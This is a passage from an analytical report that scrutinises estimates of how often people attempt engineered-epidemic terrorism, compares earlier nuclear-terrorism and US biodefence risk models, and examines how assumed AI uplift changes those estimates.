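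| Attempts observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 |
| 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 3 |

In his main text, Righetti settles on two attempts by science graduates in 30 years. For 20 million people, that is 2 in 600 million *person-years* (people multiplied by years), or 0.003 per million, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.012. He instead writes "2 per 200M", which gives 0.01 per million.

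Even when there are no events, we can set an upper limit on the yearly rate, *r*. The chance of no events in *N* years is e^(−rN), which drops to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Thirty-five years without an engineered epidemic gives a limit of 8.6% a year. It would take 2,000 years without one to bring the limit down to Righetti's 0.15%.

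The rule is more useful for attempts, because we can count person-years instead of years. The table shows how many attempts Righetti's rates imply over 30 years, and the highest rate compatible with no attempts.

| Group | Righetti's rate per million | Attempts implied in 30 years | Upper limit if nobody tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| Science graduates | 0.03 | 18 | 0.005 |
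| Everyone else | 0.01 | 60 | 0.0005 |

The rates imply about 79 serious attempts, most of them by people with almost no chance of success. START lists 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins, and few if any of those individuals wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts have gone unrecorded or the rates for the two larger groups are too high. The record hardly tests the rate for doctorate-holders, because with 1.4 attempts expected, there would be a 26% chance of seeing none.

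One case among 150,000 doctorate-holders in 30 years would give a rate of 0.22 per million, close to Righetti's 0.3. Bruce Ivins would be that case if we counted him, but the anthrax letters were not an attempt to start an epidemic.

### Comparisons with other violence

Righetti also looks at rare crimes with better records and judges whether epidemic terrorism is more or less common.

| Comparison | Data | Rate per million per year | Righetti's judgement |
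|---|---|---|---|
| Plots against American presidents | 32 since the Second World War, among about 175 million adults | 0.0025 | About as common |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 845 from 1976 to 2018, of which 158 were in public | 0.08, or 0.015 for public ones | Epidemic terrorism is over ten times rarer |
| American serial killers | 768 in the 1980s, 117 in the early 2010s | 0.3, falling to 0.05 | Epidemic terrorism is rarer, probably over ten times |
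| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 since 1970, among 333,000 pilots | 0.33 | Epidemic terrorism is over ten times rarer |
| Criminals who wanted to kill everyone | 0.5 to 3 science graduates in 20 years | 0.001 to 0.007 | Epidemic terrorism is at least as common |

The judgements in the last column matter more than the data. Nobody has measured how much rarer epidemic terrorism is than mass shootings, and "ten times" is a round number. The crimes also require different amounts of effort, since a pilot can crash an aircraft on impulse, while Righetti's definition requires a month of work.

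Righetti's main estimate also conflicts with some of these judgements. If epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, its rate should be below 0.008 per million, but he uses 0.03 for science graduates. Both rates could be right only if science graduates were several times more inclined to try than the average adult, and he makes that kind of argument only for doctorate-holders.

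The last row draws on 15 case studies by the philosopher Émile Torres. Righetti considers only about three of them close matches (Ted Kaczynski, the Aum scientist Seiichi Endo and Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters), and he adds Ivins. Harris was still at school, Endo belonged to a large organisation, and Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research. That leaves Kaczynski, who had the education and worked alone but sent bombs to individuals. The estimate of 0.5 to 3 graduates in 20 years is therefore mostly a guess about what such people would do if they had other options.

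Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* why biosecurity professionals think biological attacks are so rare. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. This explains well why most terrorists don't try, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, and a rate of one in many millions depends on such people.

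### From extreme beliefs to attempts

Another approach is to estimate how many people hold beliefs that could justify starting an epidemic, and how many of those people would act on them. Righetti considers apocalyptic groups, people who hate humanity, and radical environmentalists who want a smaller population. He credits Damon Binder with much of the framework.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
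| American adults with such beliefs | 0.05% | 0.5% | Sizes of online communities, and internet searches |
| Believers who support violence | 2% | 8%, then multiplied by 4 | Polls of supporters of other causes |
| Supporters of violence who act in a given year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 | Crimes by jihadists, the far right and environmental activists |
| Acts that are attempts at an epidemic | 10% | 50% | Judgement |

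The median estimate is 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million American adults, or one a year per 2.1 billion people. The 90% interval runs from 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year.

Every step of the estimate relies on a debatable proxy. Righetti acknowledges that members of an online forum for people who hate humanity may be joking. How often people act on their beliefs depends on what counts as acting. Among British environmentalists who support illegal protest, about 1 in 830 faces charges each year, but only 1 in 4.5 million kills anyone. Righetti's range of 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600,000 is a compromise between the rates for minor crimes and murder.

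The last step may be the weakest. *Going Viral*, an article in the West Point journal *CTC Sentinel*, notes that only 38 of the more than 200,000 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, or 0.02%, involved biological weapons. Using that share instead of 10% to 50% would lower the result about a thousandfold. People who want humanity to disappear are presumably more interested in epidemics than the average terrorist is, but nobody knows how much more.

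Righetti regards the result as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people with no clear ideology. Those omissions do lower the estimate, but a single overly generous step elsewhere could cancel them out. The result is also a median, whereas expected deaths depend on the mean. The mean is 0.46 attempts a year, or 1 in 460 million, almost the same as Hadshar's estimate.

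### What survey respondents said

Williams and colleagues asked survey respondents what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Righetti summarises the answers as about 10 per million for experts in biology and 0.1 per million for others, well above his own rates.

With the rest of Righetti's model unchanged, the survey's estimates of attempts would imply about a 4% chance of an epidemic each year. Yet the median expert in the same survey put the chance of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Different thresholds and lower estimates of laboratory success could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Two respondents' answers implied that 1 in 1,000 doctorate-holders would try each year, or 150 attempts among 150,000 people. Righetti uses the survey only as an upper bound, which seems right because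 people find it hard to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 10 million when they have no cases to compare.

### Attempts that nobody hears about

The best argument that the true rate is well above the recorded one is that the record misses most attempts. As evidence, Righetti compares the roughly eight public ricin incidents in America this century with some experts' guess of over ten would-be users a year.

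The number of publicly known attempts depends on how an attempt is defined. Bergen and Rowland (2013) reported that police had arrested eight people since September 2001 for trying to make ricin for political violence, only two of whom had made or obtained it. Their count excludes people with other motives. ADL's *Extremists and the Ricin Threat* describes three unrelated cases of ricin letters in the spring of 2013 in which none of the suspects seems to have had an extreme ideology.

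American authorities found ricin or arrested people planning to make it in at least ten cases between 2002 and 2013, counting all motives. ABC17 News lists further mailings in 2018 and 2020. That makes at least a dozen cases, or about one every two years, and reduces the gap between public cases and the experts' guess from thirtyfold to twentyfold.

Searching the news harder probably wouldn't close the gap, because Bellingcat's *Use of Ricin* (2018) calls the online list that Righetti used "reasonably comprehensive". If the experts are right, most cases never become public. That is possible, because American state and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and they may prefer not to publicize some cases.

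However, the experts were talking about intentions, while Righetti's rate counts only people who keep trying for a month. He assumes that after the first month, half the people drop out each time the duration doubles. If that were true from the first day, about one in 30 people who started would last a month. Ten people a year would then become one every three years, which is the public rate Righetti started with. The whole thirtyfold gap could therefore come from comparing intentions with sustained efforts.

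Other evidence also suggests that early plots are missing. START's *Ricin Letters Mailed to President and Senator* sorts biological plots and attacks from 1990 to 2011 by how far they went. Only 22% stopped at interest or plotting, while 44% got as far as trying to acquire an agent. If most people give up early, there should be more cases at the first stage than at the second. But many of the people missing from the data would have given up within a month, and Righetti's rate shouldn't include them.

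### Waves and imitation

Poisson intervals assume that one attempt doesn't make another more likely, but terrorists copy each other. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. Some studies have also found that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to more of them.

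The ricin letters of 2013 may be a small example of cases clustering. If cases happen independently about once every two years, the chance of three or more in any particular three months is about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one such quarter in 25 years is about 3%. The suspects weren't working together, but news of the first letters could have given others the idea.

A record with no attempts is less reassuring if attempts come in waves. Suppose a wave arrives on average once every 50 years and brings five attempts. The long-run average is 0.1 attempts a year, but a 30-year record would have a 55% chance of containing no attempts. If attempts were independent and had the same average, that chance would be only 5%. The rule of three still applies to the number of waves, but with five attempts in each, the upper limit on attempts is five times what it would be if attempts were independent.

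An estimate can allow for a wave of attempts, but predicting one is much harder. After Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, many experts expected other groups to follow its example, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, while others thought terrorists would stick to conventional weapons. No biological attack by terrorists since then has killed as many people.

COVID-19 is a more relevant test, because it showed everyone what a virus can do. Righetti cites research suggesting that the pandemic did not make biological weapons more salient to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. CTC Sentinel (2022) argued that it was likely to discourage most terrorist groups but might encourage apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists, and some extreme right-wing and Islamist groups. The article also argued that the overall effect on bioterrorism would likely be small. For Righetti's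 estimate, the few groups that the pandemic might encourage matter most, because discouraging groups that would never have tried does not lower the attempt rate.

### Could overlapping lists reveal the missing cases?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called *capture-recapture*, and it also works with lists of people or events. If one list has *n₁* cases, another has *n₂*, and *m* cases appear on both, the estimated total is

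n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose two researchers independently compile lists of lone actors who pursued biological agents. One finds eight, the other finds seven, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 14, which implies that three appear on neither list. With so few cases, the estimate is unstable. If mistakes in matching names reduced the overlap from four to two, the estimate would double to 28.

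The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Public lists of terrorist plots break this assumption because they draw on the same news stories and court files. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated total too low.

The method also can't count cases that had no chance of appearing on either list. For example, there might be 20 plots that reached the courts and 100 that nobody noticed. If each researcher finds half of the 20 at random, the lists will have ten cases each and about five in common. The resulting estimate would be about 20 plots, when there were actually 120.

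Comparing a public list with a confidential one would narrow the estimate of the attempt rate more than another study of the same news reports. It could show whether the public record contains half of the cases known to the authorities or a thirtieth. Government agencies could compare police or intelligence files with START's database and publish only the totals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might have a third list, of orders they refused because they suspected the customer. These sources would still miss people who worked alone for a month and gave up without buying anything suspicious.

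### Two rates, thirty times apart

In his appendix, Righetti averages the rates based on past incidents with the one based on beliefs, and concludes that a given person has a 1 in 1 billion chance per year of seriously attempting epidemic terrorism [1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million]. That is 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the 0.03 he uses for science graduates in the main text. Among 20 million graduates, that would mean one attempt every 50 years, although Righetti writes 25. The main-text rate would mean one every 20 months.

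Much of the gap probably comes from a copying error. The appendix gives the rate of plots against presidents as 1 per 400 million person-years. The main text gives it as 32 per 400 million, apparently by combining the number of plots with a rate that already accounts for it. This raises the rate from 0.0025 to 0.08 per million person-years, which Righetti rounds to 0.1.

He doesn't say how he arrived at 0.03, but it is the geometric midpoint of the main text's two central figures, 0.01 from the CBRN cases and 0.1 from the presidential plots:

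√(0.01 × 0.1) = 0.03

Correcting the rate for presidential plots gives a midpoint of 0.005. Correcting the person-years for the CBRN cases as well lowers it to about 0.003, a tenth of the published rate. The estimate in the appendix is even lower because it is partly based on the calculation from beliefs, which the main text uses only as a lower bound.

The effect on the final probability depends on whether the correction also applies to doctorate-holders. Righetti sets their rate at ten times the rate for science graduates, so an error in the graduate rate should carry over to theirs. The table keeps his other factors at their central values.

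| Attempt rates | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Main text | 0.15% |
| Science graduates at 0.001 per million, others unchanged | 0.12% |
| Doctorate-holders at the same rate as science graduates (0.03) | 0.05% |
| All three rates divided by 10 | 0.015% |
| All three rates divided by 30 | 0.005% |
| Everyone at 0.001 per million | 0.002% |

Changing only the rate for science graduates makes little difference in the baseline, because they account for only a fifth of the attacks. The change matters more in Righetti's scenario of AI assistance, where many more of these graduates can do the laboratory work. Dividing their rate by 30 in that scenario lowers the annual chance of an epidemic from about 1.1% to 0.5%.

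The larger reductions depend on the tenfold ratio between doctorate-holders and science graduates, which the reviewers disagreed about. Four suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, for instance because they tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. The median superforecaster in the review gave science graduates a range of 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times higher than Righetti's.

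A rate of 0.03 for science graduates could still be justified if enough of their attempts went unrecorded. The record would have to be missing about eight in nine of their attempts if two of the known cases are genuine, and nearly all of them if none is. Righetti doesn't make that argument, because he assumes that missing attempts and the rarity of epidemic intent roughly cancel out. On the cases he cites, a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 per million is easier to defend.

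We can't tell from the records whether doctorate-holders make 0.3 attempts per million people a year or 0.03. Among 150,000 people, the higher rate implies one attempt every 22 years and the lower rate one every 220 years. Thirty years without a known attempt would be unsurprising at either rate, but the estimated annual chance of an epidemic is three times as high at the higher rate.

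## Earlier estimates for nuclear terrorism and US biodefence

Twenty years ago, analysts of nuclear terrorism had the same problem with an even shorter record. No terrorist had ever detonated a nuclear bomb, and only a handful of groups were known to have tried to get one. Two American scholars each calculated the chance that an attempt would succeed, but their answers differ by a factor of at least 59,000.

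### Two chains for a nuclear bomb

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each had a 30% chance in a given year of making a serious attempt to obtain a nuclear weapon or the material for one. This gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt could take one of four routes.

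| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

A group that succeeded had a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and, if it did, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it.

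0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6% per attempt

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4% per year

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 29% per decade

Bunn called these inputs one plausible set and invited readers to use their own. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the bomb lowers the result to 8% per decade. A writer at the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible.

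In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) put the chance of success far lower. He listed 20 barriers in the scenario he considered most likely, where a group steals highly enriched uranium with inside help and builds its own bomb. If the group had a 50% chance of passing each barrier, which he considered absurdly generous, its chance of passing all 20 would be one in 1,048,576. At one in three per barrier, which he thought more realistic, it would be one in 3.5 billion. Both figures are chances per attempt, so they should be compared with 5.6%, not 29%.

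We can find the source of the gap by sorting the 20 barriers into the stages of the shorter model.

| Stage | Bunn | Barriers in Mueller's list | Chance at 50% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the material | 20% | 5 | 3.1% | 6 |
| Move it and build a working bomb | 40% | 10 | 0.1% | 410 |
| Deliver and detonate the bomb | 70% | 5 | 3.1% | 22 |
| Whole attempt | 5.6% | 20 | 0.0001% | 59,000 |

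Most of the gap comes from the middle stage, although the two men disagree little about engineering. Mueller notes that only one or two of his barriers concern making the device. Eight of the ten barriers in that stage are wholly or partly about secrecy and loyalty. For example, the smugglers must not talk, the team must not leak, the neighbours must not get curious, and the police must not find the workshop. A group that is good at keeping secrets would probably pass several of these together. Counting the eight as one 50% barrier raises the chance of the whole attempt succeeding 128-fold, to one in 8,192.

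Mueller concedes that his barriers may not be statistically independent, but replies that even a thousandfold correction would leave odds of one in 3.5 million. That figure assumes terrorists have a one-in-three chance of clearing each barrier. If the chance is 50%, the same correction leaves odds of about one in 1,000, which is no longer negligible for an event this destructive.

Shorter chains give answers much closer to 5.6%, and Mueller himself quotes two. Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, considered ten barriers with an 80% chance of passing each, which gives 11%. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins considered three barriers with a 50% chance of passing each, which gives 12.5%. Twenty barriers would give 5.6% only if the chance of passing each were 87%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 87% from 50% for a step such as "no locals become suspicious", so the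 result depends largely on how many steps an analyst lists.

### The history behind each model

Bunn knew of three to six attempts by terrorists to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous 15 years. Two groups were active for most of that time, which implies a rate of 10% to 20% per group per year. He used 30% because he assumed that some attempts had gone undetected. With the recorded rate, his estimate would have been 11% to 21% per decade instead of 29%.

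Adding undetected attempts should also have lowered the success rate, since an attempt that nobody noticed probably failed. At 0.6 attempts a year, there would be nine attempts in 15 years, and if each had a 20% chance of success, we would expect nearly two to obtain a weapon or material. No terrorist group is known to have done so. If both rates were right, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 13%, which is mild evidence that either the attempt rate or the success rate is too high.

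Bunn also had evidence from 18 seizures of stolen uranium or plutonium that governments had confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of the known thefts seems to have involved a real buyer. He recognised that this sample suffers from selection bias, because competent thieves who already have a buyer are the least likely to be caught.

Mueller relied more on comparisons than on past attempts. The September 2001 hijackers needed a small group of loyal men, some flight training and a few hours, whereas a nuclear plot would need scientists, criminals and months or years of secrecy. For smuggling, he cites an estimate that 35% to 70% of the cocaine sent from South America never arrives, which is something like a base rate. That is consistent with his 50% estimate, though drug traffickers can tolerate losing shipments and would presumably take more care with a single irreplaceable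 one.

He also cited failed predictions. In 1995 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out, unless governments took determined action. In 2004 Allison judged such an attack on America within ten years more likely than not "on the current path". These failures are a good reason to distrust confident warnings, but they don't favour an estimate of one in a million over one in a hundred.

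Bunn's model is more useful for comparing policies than for its headline figure. On his assumptions, better security at nuclear sites cuts the ten-year probability from 29% to 14%. A counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the others' chance of success by 40% cuts it to about 15%, so the two policies are almost equally good. Bunn gives 9.4% for the counterterrorism policy because his calculation mistakenly starts from the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% probability per attempt.

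### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied.

| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Mean, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
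| Major biological attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered any attack, including one by a government, while the others covered terrorist attacks. For biological and chemical attacks, the questionnaire specified "numerous fatalities" but gave no number.

Lugar added that the combined risk of some such attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. Righetti cites the 50% as the experts' estimate, but no question asked for it. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not work out where either figure came from. One possibility is that somebody multiplied the medians as if the four risks were independent:

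1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

The same calculation for ten years gives 67%, or 69% if the ten-year chemical median was really 20%. A median of 20% seems likely because Booker and colleagues count only 35 of the 80 answers below 20%. Lugar warns that the risks are not independent, which may explain the wording "as high as".

The experts disagreed widely. Asked the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, one answered zero and four answered 100%. Across the eight questions in the table, 12% of the answers were in the fifties, compared with about 4% in the forties and 4% in the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many people wrote exactly 50%. Some of these people may have meant only that they didn't know.

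Critics of the survey suspected that the experts were biased towards high answers. People who worry about these weapons are more likely to specialise in them, and a larger threat makes their expertise more valuable.

### What the quiet years show

Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks had happened by 2024 and conclude that the experts predicted poorly. This is true of the four who were certain of a nuclear attack, but it is too harsh on the group as a whole. If the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack really was 29%, a decade would pass without one 71% of the time.

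Booker and colleagues also calculate that, at the experts' average five-year rates, there was roughly an even chance of seeing no attack of a given type in 15 years. The absence of attacks is therefore little evidence against the experts' forecasts. When Booker and colleagues illustrate how to update the survey's averages, the years without an attack lower the probability of a nuclear attack within five years only from 16.4% to 12.8%, and within ten years from 29.2% to 23.2%.

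Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the chance of an attack is 29% per decade and that it is 1%. After one quiet decade, the probability that the lower figure is right is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.71) = 58%

Raising this to 95% would take nine decades without an attack. If the choice is between probabilities of 1% and 0.01% per decade, it would take about 3,000 years.

The physicist Richard Garwin made a more testable forecast in 2007, when he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If that had been right and the risk had stayed constant, the chance of reaching 2024 without such an explosion would have been about 2%.

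Lugar's four categories together test the forecasts slightly better than any single category does. If the risks were independent, the mean forecasts would imply only a 20% chance of a decade with no attack of any type. But the risks are probably linked, since the same groups might pursue several kinds of weapon, and that would make the chance of no attack higher than 20%.

Vague forecasts are even harder to score. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* describes this as a prediction about biological or nuclear weapons. Mueller points out that, read literally, the prediction would come true if someone released a few germs and killed nobody. US law also counts hand grenades as weapons of mass destruction.

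### The Homeland Security assessment

The US government needed estimates to decide which biological threats to spend money on. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment every two years. The Department of Homeland Security completed the first in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents by risk.

The assessment used an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each decision or chance event between the start of a plot and its consequences. Dozens of specialists supplied probabilities for the branches, including those for the terrorists' choices of agent and target. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, and separate models estimated how many people would fall ill or die.

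The department asked the National Academies to review the method. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), summarised its case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that the disease models needed inputs that nobody had data on for any of the agents, so the results looked far more precise than they were. The committee unanimously concluded that the assessment was unsuitable for managing risk and should not be the basis for later ones.

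The Department of Homeland Security had seen a draft and disputed nearly all of this. Its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) accepts only one of the alleged mathematical errors and says that it had no effect on the results. The review adds that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. Outsiders can't settle the argument about errors, because much of the assessment was secret. The department also produced both analyses, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent check would be.

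In public, the Department of Homeland Security was more conciliatory. It promised in 2008 to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its future assessments, leaving itself to decide which ones qualified.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee's most important objection applies to any model with a fixed probability of attack. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may respond to stronger buildings in one city by attacking another. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each of the terrorist's choices instead of taking it from an expert.

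Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox developed the argument in a 2011 article, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that attackers research their options before choosing, so they may act on information that the defender's experts don't have. Suppose one of ten buildings has a broken alarm and the defender doesn't know which. An expert can correctly give each building a 10% chance of being the vulnerable one, but a burglar who checks all ten before choosing will find it every time.

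Fixed probabilities can also lead a defender to choose the wrong defence. Suppose experts think 80% of attackers would choose target A and 20% would choose target B, and the two targets are equally valuable. The defender can protect A heavily or spread the same money across both.

| Defence | Success at A | Success at B | Overall, if choices stay fixed | Overall, if attackers pick the weaker target |
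|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| All on A | 10% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Spread across both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With fixed probabilities, spending all the money on A looks best and seems to cut successful attacks by two-thirds. But if attackers notice and switch to B, that plan barely helps, and spreading the money is much better.

Parnell and colleagues give another argument that seems weaker. They say that experts before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, so the calculated risk would have looked insignificant. But dividing a risk among many targets doesn't reduce the total. If an attack is certain and there are 100 equally likely targets, the risk to each is 1% and the total is still 100%. The real difficulty is that the probabilities change when we act on them.

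The department replied that its experts had already considered how terrorists think when they gave their probabilities. That is a fair reply to the charge that it had treated terrorists as mindless, but it doesn't solve the problem in the table, because a single probability elicited under current defences can't show what attackers would do once those defences change.

Officials had a stronger case when they criticised the alternatives. Two of the committee's proposed models assumed an attacker who chooses whatever does the most harm. The Department of Homeland Security objected that terrorists can't know which choice that is, since even the government's models may get the consequences wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures with biological weapons support this objection. A model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker describes close to the worst case, which is useful for testing a defence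 but tends to overstate the risk.

The risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled other experts at the department's request and reported that those experts were divided over the committee's view. In a 2010 article, Ezell and colleagues argued that no single method was adequate for terrorism and that probabilistic models were still useful alongside other methods. Righetti, summarising this literature, says such models work better when analysts keep them simple, also discuss the threat in words, and consult a representative range of experts.

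The example above shows how a simple model can still help if its probabilities are conditional on the defence. Let *s* be the share of A's attackers who switch to B once A is well protected. The overall success rate with everything spent on A is then

16% + 24% × *s*

This is lower than the 25% from spreading the money only if *s* is under 37.5%. The defender needs to judge only whether more or fewer than about three in eight attackers would switch, rather than predict exactly what they will do, and can see what would change the decision. This kind of check is much harder with an event tree that has thousands of branches.

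Switching isn't always bad for the defender. Some plotters in Binder's data gave up on CBRN weapons and turned to conventional ones, which can kill many people but can't start an epidemic.

### Whether to give a number at all

Levi thought that putting numbers on nuclear terrorism usually became "intractable or meaningless", although he sometimes did it himself. The estimates of one in 18 and one in a million support his view, because they differ mainly in how two people divided up the same task. Bunn acknowledges that the choice of model typically matters far more than uncertainty in the inputs, but doesn't try to measure its effect. An interval calculated within one model leaves that effect out. JASON's warning about unvalidated models also applies here.

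People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a number. Lugar said the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 of them criticised its methods or results. Another 15 expressed doubts but used the figures anyway. Of the 94 that quoted figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. An honest analyst therefore has a good reason not to give an official a figure such as "29%" if the official is likely to remember it and forget everything else.

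The case for giving a number is that governments have to decide what to spend, and every decision implies something about the probability. Bunn puts the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion. On that figure, a programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk is worth funding if the chance of an attack is above 0.5% per decade. Someone who rejects the programme as too expensive is implicitly assuming that the chance is lower. Stating a number lets other people see that assumption and challenge it.

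Mueller's own recommendations show why this is useful. Six attempts per decade, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, make the expected loss about $2 million a year. Yet he supports securing nuclear material around the world and developing ways to trace it, which would surely cost far more. Those policies may have other benefits, but he probably doesn't believe his number literally. He describes the exercise as tentative and perhaps only illustrative.

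Estimates given in words have the same problem. Writers on nuclear terrorism have called it "not impossible", a "genuine possibility" and "very, very unlikely". Each phrase is compatible with both 5% and one in a million, so a forecaster who uses such phrases can never be shown to be wrong.

The National Academies later returned to the subject at Congress's request. Their 2023 report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, examined how analysts assess these risks but did not give its own probability estimate.

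For decisions about safeguards, a threshold such as the 0.5% above is often easier to defend than a point estimate, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may still agree on whether the probability exceeds the threshold. In the nuclear case, 29% and 3% per decade both justify the programme. The threshold still assumes that the programme would halve the risk, which is itself a forecast of how attackers would respond.

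## Adjusting the historical record for AI

Most of the plotters in these records worked without a capable AI model. To estimate how much AI could change the risk, Righetti assumed that future models would give attackers a specified amount of help. He changed some inputs, kept the rest at baseline and reran the simulation.

### What changes in the model

His main scenario assumes that a controlled trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can rebuild an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that AI lets graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

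| Input | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% to 40% | 1% to 11% | 0.05% to 1% |
| Operational success | 65%, unchanged | 26%, unchanged | 26%, unchanged |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Righetti finds that the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000 [206,000 to 4.87 million]. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% [0.15% to 12.75%], and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom attempt attacks. The share of attacks by people with doctorates falls from about three-quarters to a fifth.

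The trial in the scenario would measure only the rise from 1% to 11%. Righetti chose the other changes by judgement. The table adds them one at a time, using his central values.

| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Doctorate-holders' laboratory success rises to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
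| Attempt rates double for everyone without a doctorate | 1.13% |

The measured change therefore accounts for only about a third of the increase. Righetti argues that a model good enough to teach graduates would also help specialists, though less, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Both arguments are plausible, but he has no data on the size of either effect.

In a second scenario, AI also helps to identify a virus that could spread as COVID-19 did. Righetti raises the chance of a release causing an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

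### Why operational success stays the same

Although half of the main scenario is about planning, Righetti does not change his estimate of operational success because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Better plans would help each attacker, but the average attacker would be less able. People who can rebuild a virus without AI are unusually able, and AI would let more ordinary people do it too.

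Even if AI removed all of the selection, the second effect would lower operational success only from 26% to 20%, Righetti's figure for novices in general. The two effects would then cancel only if better planning added about six points, which seems a small gain for plans that improve from 3.5 to 7 out of 9. If we start from the 50% in his main text, however, losing the selection could lower success by 30 points, and it is easier to believe that the two effects cancel.

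If the operational success rate fell to 20% for everyone without a doctorate, the yearly chance of an epidemic in this scenario would be about 0.9%, compared with 2.0% at a 50% success rate. One reviewer of Righetti's draft raised the rate slightly but doubted that it was useful to estimate, and four others made a similar point.

### The eleven reviewers

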